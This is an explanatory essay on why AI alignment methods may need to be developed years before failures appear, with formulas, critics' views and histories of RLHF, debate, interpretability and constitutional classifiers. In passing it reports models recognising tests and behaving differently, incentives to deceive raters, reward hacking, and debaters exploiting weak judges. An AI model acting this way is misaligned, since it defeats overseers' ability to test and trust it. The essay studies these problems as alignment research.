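# The lead-time argument for developing AI alignment methods before failures appear

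## What does the lead-time argument claim?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when they cannot check its work. Some researchers work on faults that can be observed today, such as chatbots endorsing a user's harmful beliefs, while others work on faults they expect only from later, more capable systems. The lead-time argument is a reason to work on those expected faults now. A method for preventing them may take years to mature, and the faults may do serious harm soon after they first appear. If so, researchers who wait to see the faults before starting would finish too late to prevent that harm.

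### The terms

The *target failure* is the harmful behaviour that a method should prevent, and it may not yet occur in any system. For example, a model might behave well whenever it recognises a test and pursue other aims the rest of the time. Existing models already show part of this behaviour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

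*Lead time* (L) is the number of years between starting work on a method and having it tested and in use. Testing takes a lot of work. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research must show that certain behaviours stay absent even when adversaries or unfamiliar conditions make them more likely. Researchers therefore learn more from closely examining the 0.1% of cases that went wrong than from a 99.9% benchmark score. Adoption takes time too. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observed that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they called for stronger incentives for developers to adopt them.

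The *warning window* (W) is the time between the first clear observation of a failure and when it does serious harm. An odd result from one laboratory does not count as clear if half the field explains it away, because developers will not yet act on it.

*Time to need* (T) is the number of years from now until the method must work. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will begin to transform the world, and that the evidence is too weak to settle the date. Any calculation must therefore treat T as a range of possible values, each with its own probability.

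*Relevance* (q) is the fraction of early work's value that remains once researchers know the real problem. It ranges from 0, where they start again from nothing, to 1, where everything carries over.

### Four premises and what follows from them

1. Later AI systems will fail in ways that today's systems do not.
2. A method against such a failure takes L years to develop, test and bring into use.
3. The warning window W is shorter than L.
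4. Work that starts before the failure appears keeps some relevance, so q is above 0.

Let V be the date on which the failure becomes visible. Serious harm follows at V + W, and the method must work by then. Work that starts on date S produces a method at S + L, which is in time only if S + L ≤ V + W. Rearranging gives S ≤ V − (L − W), so work must start at least L − W years before the failure becomes visible. If W were as long as L, work could start when the failure became visible.

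The claim includes the words "at least" because early work may be only partly relevant. Suppose that work goes at the same pace before and after V, but each early year yields only q years of usable progress. A head start of E years then contributes qE years, and the remaining L − qE years of work must fit inside W. That requires E ≥ (L − W)/q. As q falls towards 0, the necessary head start grows without limit. This formalizes the familiar worry that nobody can prepare for a problem they have wholly misunderstood. Some critics reject the assumption of equal pace.

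If a failure becomes visible in January 2032 and gives two years of warning, serious harm begins in January 2034. A team that waits for the failure before starting on a method with a six-year lead time finishes in January 2038, four years after the harm begins. The latest safe start depends on W and q as follows.

| Warning window W | Relevance q | Head start (L − W)/q | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
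| 2 years | 1 | 4 years | January 2028 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 5 years | January 2027 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 8 years | January 2024 |
| None | 1 | 6 years | January 2026 |
| 6 years | Any | None | January 2032 |

Two of these dates have already passed. Someone choosing when to start would not know the year 2032 in advance. They would know at most that they need to start about four years before an event whose date is unknown, and the practical force of the argument depends on how likely that event is to happen in less than four years.

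The derivation gives a latest date for starting the work but doesn't show whether the work is worth doing. That also depends on how bad the harm would be and what else the same people could do. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face a similar "evidence dilemma," in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. In the terms above, the risk of acting early comes from low relevance, and the risk of waiting comes from a short warning window.

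### Steinhardt's statement of 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley, gave the argument in nearly this form in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021). He was replying to a paper by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues on the rise of foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The paper singled out two features of this trend, emergence and homogenisation. Steinhardt thought these were the right two features but that the paper had not fully worked out their implications.

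Steinhardt uses "emergence" to mean a qualitative change in behaviour that comes from increasing a quantity, as ice melts when the temperature rises. Such changes often happen at a threshold. In 2018 researchers saw the first hint of few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples, and within three years it was widespread. Arithmetic appeared in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, after only a 30-fold increase in model size, and another group found that a change as small as longer training could produce similar abilities by itself. Steinhardt expected harmful abilities to emerge in the same way, including hacking, which could enable new kinds of misuse before anyone had time to respond, and deception. Developers increasingly train models on human ratings, which gives models an incentive to deceive the raters, and better planning makes deception feasible.

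Steinhardt worried that homogenisation, the convergence of many applications on the same few methods and models, makes faults slower to correct. Developers build foundation models from enormous collections of text, images and code, and that base is hard to replace. Known faults such as harmful stereotypes had stayed in place. By the time a worse problem became apparent, machine learning might run through society's infrastructure and rest on years of subtly flawed data, with no prospect of starting over. He compared this to repairing a rocket during takeoff, which would have been much better done on the launchpad.

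His examples suggest that a new capability takes between 6 months and 5 years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to respond to new technology. Governments took over a year to reach a full policy response to the coronavirus pandemic, and after decades of effort they were still struggling with global warming. He concluded that "we need to think a decade ahead, starting now", by forecasting future systems, finding and characterising dangerous behaviours, and working on countermeasures such as anomaly detection (spotting unusual inputs or behaviour) and value alignment.

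Neither of his time spans corresponds exactly to L or W. The range of 6 months to 5 years measures how fast a capability spreads. A harm that depends on wide use would come towards the end of that span, but a harm that one capable system can cause alone could come at the very start. The range is also based on only a few examples, all of them harmless. The "years or decades" describe governments and large organisations, and are weak evidence of how long a research group needs to develop a method. If his decade is a lead time (L = 10), then with his range for W, work would have to start between 5 and 9.5 years before the failure becomes visible.

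Later events have confirmed his expectation that new kinds of failure would appear. Casper and colleagues report that new AI capabilities abruptly raised the discovery of real-world vulnerabilities in some critical software by over 1,000%, and that AI behaviour which undermines human control is now a major obstacle to safety testing. Whether milder forms of these failures gave enough warning beforehand is a separate dispute. Warnings are hard to notice when nobody is measuring the failure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study of AI systems that do alignment research, reports that some failures lack benchmarks because they are new in frontier models, or because they were too minor in weaker models to justify an evaluation.

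Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the warning window at close to zero. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a global ban on building superintelligence. Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, argues that developers must align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and that the alignment must then hold in conditions where no one could have tested it thoroughly. A companion page, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, contrasts this with submarines, which often crashed, flooded or exploded in their early years. The field matured through those accidents, but Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment cannot mature that way. If they are right, all of L must come before the danger begins, and the testing included in L can never be fully completed.

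### The test of time and early design choices

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) bases its case for starting early on how safety engineering works in general, not on sudden capabilities. Steinhardt was one of its four authors, so the two statements are not independent. The paper also uses "alignment" more narrowly, to mean building models that represent and safely optimise human values that are hard to specify. It lists alignment alongside robustness, monitoring and the safety of a system's surroundings, and its reasons for starting early cover all four areas.

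One reason is that expert review is not enough and solutions must also stand the test of time. The authors' example is the four colour theorem, which states that four colours suffice to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. A century before mathematicians proved it, Alfred Kempe published a proof that passed peer review and went unchallenged for years, until someone found a flaw. Readers could check that proof line by line, so flaws in a method that depends on the behaviour of a neural network are unlikely to be found sooner. The time needed to find them adds years to L after the method seems finished, which supports premise 2.

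The flaw in Kempe's proof may have gone unnoticed because few people examined it closely, in which case more scrutiny would have worked as well as more time. Calendar time is essential only when the work is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before, so adding people cannot shorten it in proportion. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) compares such work to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish one storey before they begin the next. He counted this as a reason to start research early, but he was less certain of it than of the other considerations he listed, and the business examples he knew of lasted a couple of years at most.

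The other reason is that unsafe design choices become hard to undo. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense that estimates developers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They also point to the Internet, whose designers built it as an academic tool without security in mind. After decades of patches, its defences are still incomplete and increasingly complicated. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, add that adding safety features late costs more and is sometimes infeasible, which leaves developers to release the system without them.

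This changes when the work must start. Suppose that in the example above the developers decide in January 2031 how they will train the system that visibly fails a year later. The method must be ready for that decision, so W is in effect minus one year and the work had to start by January 2025. However long the harm then takes to arrive, the warning gives the developers only a chance to make a costly retrofit. The weak point is the 75% figure, which comes from a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition. It is unclear whether choices about training become hard to change in the way that choices about airframes do. The answer probably differs between a model's training data, which is expensive to replace, and a filter on its outputs.

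Competition makes a late start more harmful. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Boeing made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with its rivals, and that two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Research done beforehand makes the safe design cheaper, which weakens the temptation to skip it, and gives regulators an existing method to require. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that decision-makers in a crisis choose among the ideas already available, so a method that exists by then can have an outsized influence.

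Hendrycks and colleagues note that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to the new problems of software, and they expect software's methods to fall short for machine learning. This is good support for premise 1, but it is also a reason to doubt premise 4, since methods built around the models of 2021 could work just as poorly on later models.

### Which premise each critic denies

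The conclusion needs all four premises, so a critic has to defeat only one.

- Against premise 1, the economist Robin Hanson, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, likens an AI that escapes its owners' control to a coup in a firm or an army, a danger that existing methods usually handle well enough.
- Against a fixed L in premise 2, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* contains a model in which safety work speeds up sharply once researchers can study the real system.
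- Against premise 3, Hanson told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that he expects concrete signs of problems before it is too late.
- Against a high q in premise 4, Ord argues that people are "nearsighted" about time, seeing a threat less well the further off it lies, so that early work easily goes to the wrong problem.

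## How long have safety methods taken to mature?

The lead-time argument depends on the length of the lead time L. If L were usually a few months, nobody would need to start before a failure appeared. The best evidence about L comes from existing methods, four of which have stages clear enough to date. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge who could not settle the question alone. Interpretability research aims to explain what happens inside a model. Constitutional classifiers are filters that the AI company Anthropic uses with its models to block dangerous requests and answers.

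| Method | First paper | First success on language models | Deployment | Independent evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | September 2019 for style, September 2020 for summaries | By March 2022 | 2023, when outside researchers compared it with a simpler method |
| Debate | May 2018 | 2023, with a text hidden from the judge | None reported by late 2026 | Mixed results, 2022 to 2026 |
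| Interpretability | Work on image models from 2014 | 2021 | Trial audits by April 2025 | Several groups can find concepts inside models; none had a reliable diagnostic tool by April 2025 |
| Constitutional classifiers | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | Builds up only as attackers try to break them |

RLHF took almost five years to go from first paper to product, and the classifiers took less than one. Debate has not reached a product after eight years. It is more useful to ask what took up the time in each case than to average such different numbers.

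### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not write down as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on this. They showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. From the answers they trained a second network, the reward model, to score each moment of behaviour. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two clips, the reward model predicts that a person prefers clip 1 with probability

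exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If one clip scores a point higher than another, people should therefore prefer it about 73% of the time. The agent then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its predicted score, while people keep judging new clips of its behaviour. They judged less than 1% of that behaviour. About an hour of their time was enough to teach the agent a backflip, for which nobody had a suitable formula.

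In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled up the existing idea of learning from human feedback. They list experiments going back to 2009, but these used simpler tasks, and some assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features that researchers had picked by hand.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a version of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released that year. Training it to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style took only 5,000 human comparisons, and people preferred its vivid continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarization went worse, because even after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied. It took whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time.

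Labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and that training had therefore rewarded whatever was easy to check. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the labellers only 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time. Labels arrived while the model was training, so the researchers often found bad ones only after the run had finished.

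Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed this a year later. They collected labels in large batches between training runs, gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 46%, because chance agreement is 50% on pairs and 25% on four-way choices. Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger trained without human feedback.

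In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended training with human feedback from one task to almost any instruction. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank GPT-3's outputs, and trained on prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI. On tasks where answers should use only information from a given text, the resulting InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By 2022, customers were using the InstructGPT models in production.

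OpenAI staff ran the 2019, 2020 and 2022 experiments, and labellers paid by OpenAI made most of the judgments. Outside evidence followed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), in which a Stanford group compared RLHF with their own method of training directly on the preferences. Their method was much simpler to run, controlled the sentiment of text better, and matched or beat RLHF on summaries and short dialogues. The comparison supports training on human preferences in general, but it also suggests that the method OpenAI had refined over several years was more complicated than necessary.

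RLHF still covers only part of alignment, which the previous section defined to include cases where people cannot check the AI's work. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach does not directly deal with problems that arise only with superhuman systems. The copying summaries show how quickly judges can become the weak point, even on an easily checked task like summarising a Reddit post. Five years is therefore the lead time for only the easier part of the problem.

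### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to supervise answers that people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. Each system's reward depends only on winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a statement they can assess, rather than weigh every fact about both places.

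In theory, this lets a judge check claims that would be far too hard to verify alone. Suppose a system states how many prime numbers lie below a trillion. The judge cannot count them, but can ask for the count in each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent points out which. After about 40 halvings, a single number remains, and the judge can test whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds and perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

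Dialogue systems in 2018 were far below human level, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits instead. The debaters revealed six pixels to a judge, a small program that had to name the digit. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Theoretical work since then has removed obstacles one at a time. The 2018 paper noted that its scheme for checking long computations worked only for systems without randomness. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites a progress report by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano from February 2020 and a post from that December on the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater makes a persuasive argument that is too tangled for the judge to evaluate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extended the theory to systems with randomness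 and removed the assumption that the honest debater can simulate an AI system for an exponentially large number of steps. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a further version that makes obfuscated arguments less of a threat.

Researchers are still developing the basic theory of debate eight years after the original proposal, and one large gap concerns training. The 2018 proof assumes that the debaters already play perfectly and does not show whether training would produce such debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight, the field that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check directly.

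Experiments on debate with language models began in earnest once the models could argue. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a passage they could not read in full. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate did help when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that without hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The early gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages rather than from debate helping the judge spot false arguments, which would be a much stronger result.

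Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested the harder case, in which a weaker AI judge sees the whole problem and a stronger model's proposed answer. They compared a judge that heard only the model defending its answer with one that also heard a critic. On programming and logic problems, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

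Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on ten little-known topics in science and technology. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing a single adviser did not help. The gain is real, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy started low partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken general belief. AI judges improved less reliably. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance.

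Researchers have only very recently moved from judging debates to training models on them. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues improved a model's mathematical reasoning this way in 2026, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. That same year, Kenton and colleagues published the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. These results suggest that debate is now roughly where RLHF was in 2019, with partial successes and models that learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

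### Interpretability

Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers in a modern AI model. Interpretability researchers try to find which patterns among those numbers stand for which concepts, and how the patterns combine to produce an answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recounted the field's history in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025).

Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found single artificial neurons in image models that responded to wheels or cars, and saw how a car detector drew on wheel detectors. In 2021 Anthropic turned to language models and soon found mechanisms for copying and for matching sequences. But most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts, because a model can store more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. This overlap, called superposition, blocked progress for a while. Researchers got past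 it with the sparse autoencoder, a tool from signal processing that finds combinations of neurons, known as features, that each correspond to a single concept.

Anthropic went on to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so these could be 3% of the total or less. Researchers then began tracing circuits, which are groups of features that work together. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas, which leads it to answer Austin. In a trial, one Anthropic team planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

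Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on reaching it within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both arrive on those dates, the scan will come three to nine years after the systems it is meant to examine.

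The comparison is harsh because it uses his earliest date for powerful AI, 2026 or 2027, which was not necessarily his most likely one. He also stressed that partial progress helps, because each advance makes some faults easier to find. He argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a one- or two-year lead, and that they could spend part of it finishing interpretability research. But on his own figures, even two years would not close the smallest gap.

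Anthropic has a nearer and more modest goal, which is to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That date is still ahead, and it will be hard to judge whether the goal has been met. A team can count how many planted faults it finds, but nobody knows how many unplanted faults a model has, so it is unclear how many the team would have to find to have found "most" of them. Planted faults are also easier to find than faults that arose in training and that nobody has described. Amodei runs a company that invests in this research and hopes to profit from it, so he is well informed but also has a reason to be optimistic.

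### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic published its constitutional classifiers and put them into use in the same year, 2025. The company writes a "constitution", a list of rules about what content is acceptable, and a language model uses it to generate many examples of allowed and forbidden text. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples to screen user requests and AI responses.

This was quick for several reasons. Users were already finding jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving answers it should refuse, so researchers could test a defence the day they built it. Filters also sit outside the main model, so the company could add them without retraining it, and the company that invented them also needed them. However, the quick release does not prove that the filters are strong. Amodei wrote in the same year that there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks and that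 the only way to discover one is by trying.

These conditions are mostly missing for the failures that concern the lead-time argument. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, developers cannot rely on thousands of users to produce new examples of the failure every day. A filter could block some of the harm, but only if its makers knew what to look for.

### What took the time, and what an earlier start would change

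RLHF took time to mature partly because language models were not yet good enough to train with it. Debate was delayed for the same reason, since nobody could run a worthwhile natural-language debate between models in 2018. Starting earlier does not make such models arrive sooner, and can only help researchers finish the preparatory work before they do.

To see how much this matters, split L into three parts. Let *a* be the years of work that researchers can do without a capable enough model, *b* the years of work that need one, and *c* the years of adoption. If work starts on date S and the model becomes available on date M, the method is in use at

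max(S + a, M) + b + c.

Starting earlier helps until S + a equals M, when preparation finishes just as the model arrives. With any earlier start, preparation finishes before the model arrives, and the years in between make the history look longer but are not evidence that anyone needed to start so soon.

In the previous section's example, a failure becomes visible in January 2032, serious harm begins in January 2034 and the method takes six years (*a* = 2, *b* = 3, *c* = 1). If the first models that researchers can test on are the ones that show the failure, M is January 2032. Even a team that has already finished its preparation can't get the method into use until January 2036, two years after serious harm begins. A team that waits for the failure before starting gets the method into use in January 2038, so starting early saves only two years. If researchers can study milder versions of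 the failure in weaker models from January 2030, a team that starts by January 2028 has the method in use by January 2034, just in time. An early start therefore helps much more when researchers have something to test on.

Ouyang and colleagues worked on current systems instead of ones that do not yet exist because they thought a clear feedback loop on what works was essential. But their method predates the systems they worked on. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote of concerns about misalignment between people's values and the objectives of AI systems, and used the method to train agents on video games. Most of it carried over to language models, so a tested method was available when GPT-2 appeared.

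Delay also comes from steps that have to be done in order. Ziegler and colleagues had to see their models copying before anyone knew that the labelling was at fault, and only then could Stiennon and colleagues fix it, which took a year. Doubling the staff in 2018 would not have revealed the problem, because it did not yet exist. Interpretability has the longest sequence of such steps. Researchers needed to know that neurons mix concepts before they looked for a way to separate those concepts, and they needed separate features before they could trace circuits between them.

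Some gaps that look serial were probably due to neglect. Irving and colleagues knew in 2018 that their scheme could not handle randomness. The solution was mathematical and required no new model, but it took until November 2023. Amodei notes that Arora and colleagues had described the basic idea of superposition in 2016 and that the sparse autoencoder already existed in signal processing. Someone who knew both fields might have combined the two ideas earlier, though this is easy to say in hindsight. When a problem goes unstudied because too few people are available, either more people or an earlier start could have shortened the delay.

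| Cause of delay | Example | Would an earlier start help? | Would more people help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial steps | Labelling faults in 2019, fixed in 2020 | Yes, if the steps do not need a newer model | Little |
| Waiting for capable models | Debate in words after 2018 | Only by finishing the preparation first | No |
| Neglect | Debate theory for systems with randomness, 2018 to 2023 | Yes | Yes |
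| Slow adoption | Methods that cost a lot or weaken the model | Partly, by making the method cheaper in advance | Partly |

Getting RLHF adopted caused little delay. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and customers preferred the result. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a method with a high "alignment tax", meaning extra cost or lost performance, might not be adopted at all. Early work can lower that tax. For example, Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique provides most of debate's benefit, which makes a future product cheaper to run. The four histories probably understate how much adoption can delay a method, because in each case people at leading AI companies did much of the work, and those companies could use the results. A university method with a cost and no commercial benefit would be harder to get adopted, as the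 unused methods noted in the Singapore Consensus suggest.

### How far the histories can be trusted

These four cases are a small sample, and some of the same people were involved in more than one. Paul Christiano is an author of all four RLHF papers and of the original debate paper. Dario Amodei is an author of three of the RLHF papers and of the debate paper, and he leads the company behind much of the interpretability work. Some of the gaps between papers may therefore reflect what a small group of people chose to work on next rather than how long the problems took to solve.

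The choice of starting date matters as much. RLHF took about 13 years counted from the experiments of 2009, 4.75 years from the 2017 paper, and 2.5 years from the first success with a language model. With a warning window of two years and full relevance, the formula L − W from the previous section gives a necessary head start of 11 years, 2.75 years or six months, respectively. People can therefore support a long or a short lead time by choosing the date that suits them. The 2017 date is the most defensible for planning, since researchers then began working on the method in a form that resembles the one in use, but the count from 2017 still includes time spent waiting for language models.

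Such a list leaves out methods that failed, which makes L look too short. Suppose each approach takes five years and has a one-in-three chance of working. Researchers who try one approach after another need 15 years on average to find one that works. If three teams try different approaches at the same time, and their chances of success are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one works within five years. Accounting for failures therefore strengthens the case for starting early where researchers are scarce, and for trying several approaches at once where they are not. Debate and interpretability also make L look too short, because both are unfinished and their true lead times are longer than the table can show.

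Other factors suggest that L is an overestimate. The classifiers show that a method can take months to mature when the failure is visible and the fix is an add-on. *Direct Preference Optimization* appeared 14 months after InstructGPT and introduced a method that worked on language models from the start, because the tasks, data and competing method already existed. Later methods build on such groundwork and may mature faster than the first of their kind. AI systems that do part of the research could shorten the time further.

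These histories are relevant to Ord's doubt about how early serial work must start, which he based on business examples that took a couple of years at most. He thought it foolish to save research for the last possible year, because adding people late brings diminishing returns, but he could not tell whether the gain from starting sooner outweighs the risk of working on the wrong problem.

RLHF's history fits his view fairly well. Only one step clearly had to wait for a previous result, and it took a year. The rest of the delay had other causes. Interpretability fits less easily. Going from the first mechanisms in language models to circuits and trial audits took from 2021 to 2025, and each stage built on the one before. Business projects are also a poor guide to research, because a builder knows how many storeys the skyscraper will have, while interpretability researchers in 2021 did not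 know that superposition stood in their way. Even so, the steps that had to happen in sequence needed at most four years, and perhaps less, since better-connected researchers might have found the sparse autoencoder sooner. The record supports starting a few years ahead on work with a long chain of steps, but gives little support for starting decades ahead. Such a start would probably mostly resemble the years before 2017 in RLHF's history, when researchers had the central idea but no large models to use it on.

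## What does it cost to build for a problem guessed wrongly?

RLHF's inventors lost little by spending years on it before 2017, because their central idea still worked when large language models arrived. Researchers who start early on a wrong idea spend just as many years on work that turns out to have low relevance q. Toby Ord and Robin Hanson have each explained why they expect this to happen often.

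### Ord's nearsightedness argument

The further off a threat is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take, how likely it is and how to work on it. In his 2014 essay, Ord imagined a researcher who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later find that AI was not the most critical risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, or that regulation mattered more than technical work. Mainstream AI researchers might have solved her problem anyway, or later researchers might have tools that make the same work much easier. Ord wrote that nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but that she had exposed herself to bad luck when she could have waited.

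He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. This was a rough judgement about a gap of 25 to 35 years. Experts in a survey he cited gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and the leading researchers among them said 2050. If relevance falls by the same fraction each year and reaches a tenth after 30 years, it falls about 7% a year, so work done ten years ahead keeps 46% of its value and work done four years ahead keeps 74%. Steady decay is a generous assumption if the field changes abruptly, as it does when a new type of AI system replaces an old one.

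Ord's estimate of a tenth also includes factors that don't affect q. Early work can be fully relevant yet add nothing because somebody else would have done it anyway. Better tools make later work easier without making early work less relevant. Only working on the wrong risk or the wrong approach lowers q, so q could be well above a tenth even if Ord's estimate is right.

### Hanson's case for saving the money

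Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that most work on the dangers of any technology consists of fixing faults in actual systems, and that people can do little of it before those systems exist. He saw some use in thinking abstractly about what might go wrong, but thought 100 people, or perhaps as few as ten, would be enough for that.

He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of preparing for nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. Engineers do study accidents that have never happened, he said, but they work from a specific design. The builders of a nuclear plant can ask what happens if one pipe bursts while a certain strut breaks, and then change the plan, which they could not do with only an abstract description of a power station.

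On Overcoming Bias in 2022, Hanson wrote that detailed knowledge of how systems do their tasks has usually been the key to controlling them. He added a financial argument, which is that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later. If a fund earns a return of r a year above inflation, a dollar saved for t years buys

(1 + r)^t / q

times as much relevant work as a dollar spent today. At a return of 5% over four years, the saver gets about 2.4 times as much if q is 0.5 and about 12 times as much if q is 0.1. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. At 3% a year for 100 years, the saver gets 19 times as much even if early work is fully relevant.

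By this calculation, saving money to spend on the problem later is always better than working on it now. The weak point is the assumption that money can buy the work when it is needed. It can't if the work has to be done one step after another, or if too few people know how to do it. Hanson accepts that people would have to act early if a dangerous AI appeared suddenly and fully formed, but he expects problems to be visible in time.

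The example of the year 1000 also makes Hanson's case look stronger than it is. Nobody then had a reactor or any nuclear physics, whereas alignment researchers in 2026 have working language models, some of which can already distinguish tests from real use, so they have some of the detail Hanson wanted. His argument is strongest against work on systems that nobody can build yet.

### What four early years buy

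Suppose researchers have one year after a failure in which they know exactly what problem they face. A team that works through that year does one year of fully relevant work. If the same team starts four years earlier, and each early year yields q relevant years, it does 1 + 4q years of relevant work. That is 1.4 years at q = 0.1 and 3 years at q = 0.5, for five years of labour in both cases. Each extra relevant year takes ten years of early labour at q = 0.1 and two at q = 0.5.

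Someone who waits could use the same amount of labour by hiring five teams for the one year. How much the teams get done depends on how well they can share the work.

| Plan | Team-years spent | Relevant years, q = 0.1 | Relevant years, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team, from the failure on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One team, from four years before | 5 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Five teams from the failure on, work divides perfectly | 5 | 5 | 5 |
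| Five teams from the failure on, √5 times the progress of one | 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Five teams from the failure on, work cannot be divided | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The square root only illustrates work that divides badly. On that assumption, starting early is better than waiting when q is above about 0.31. If the work divides perfectly, waiting is always better. If it cannot be divided at all, starting early is better than nothing even when q is 0.1.

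The team also needs enough relevant years in total to finish the method. If the method takes three, the early team with q = 0.5 finishes just in time. With q = 0.1, it would have to start 20 years ahead.

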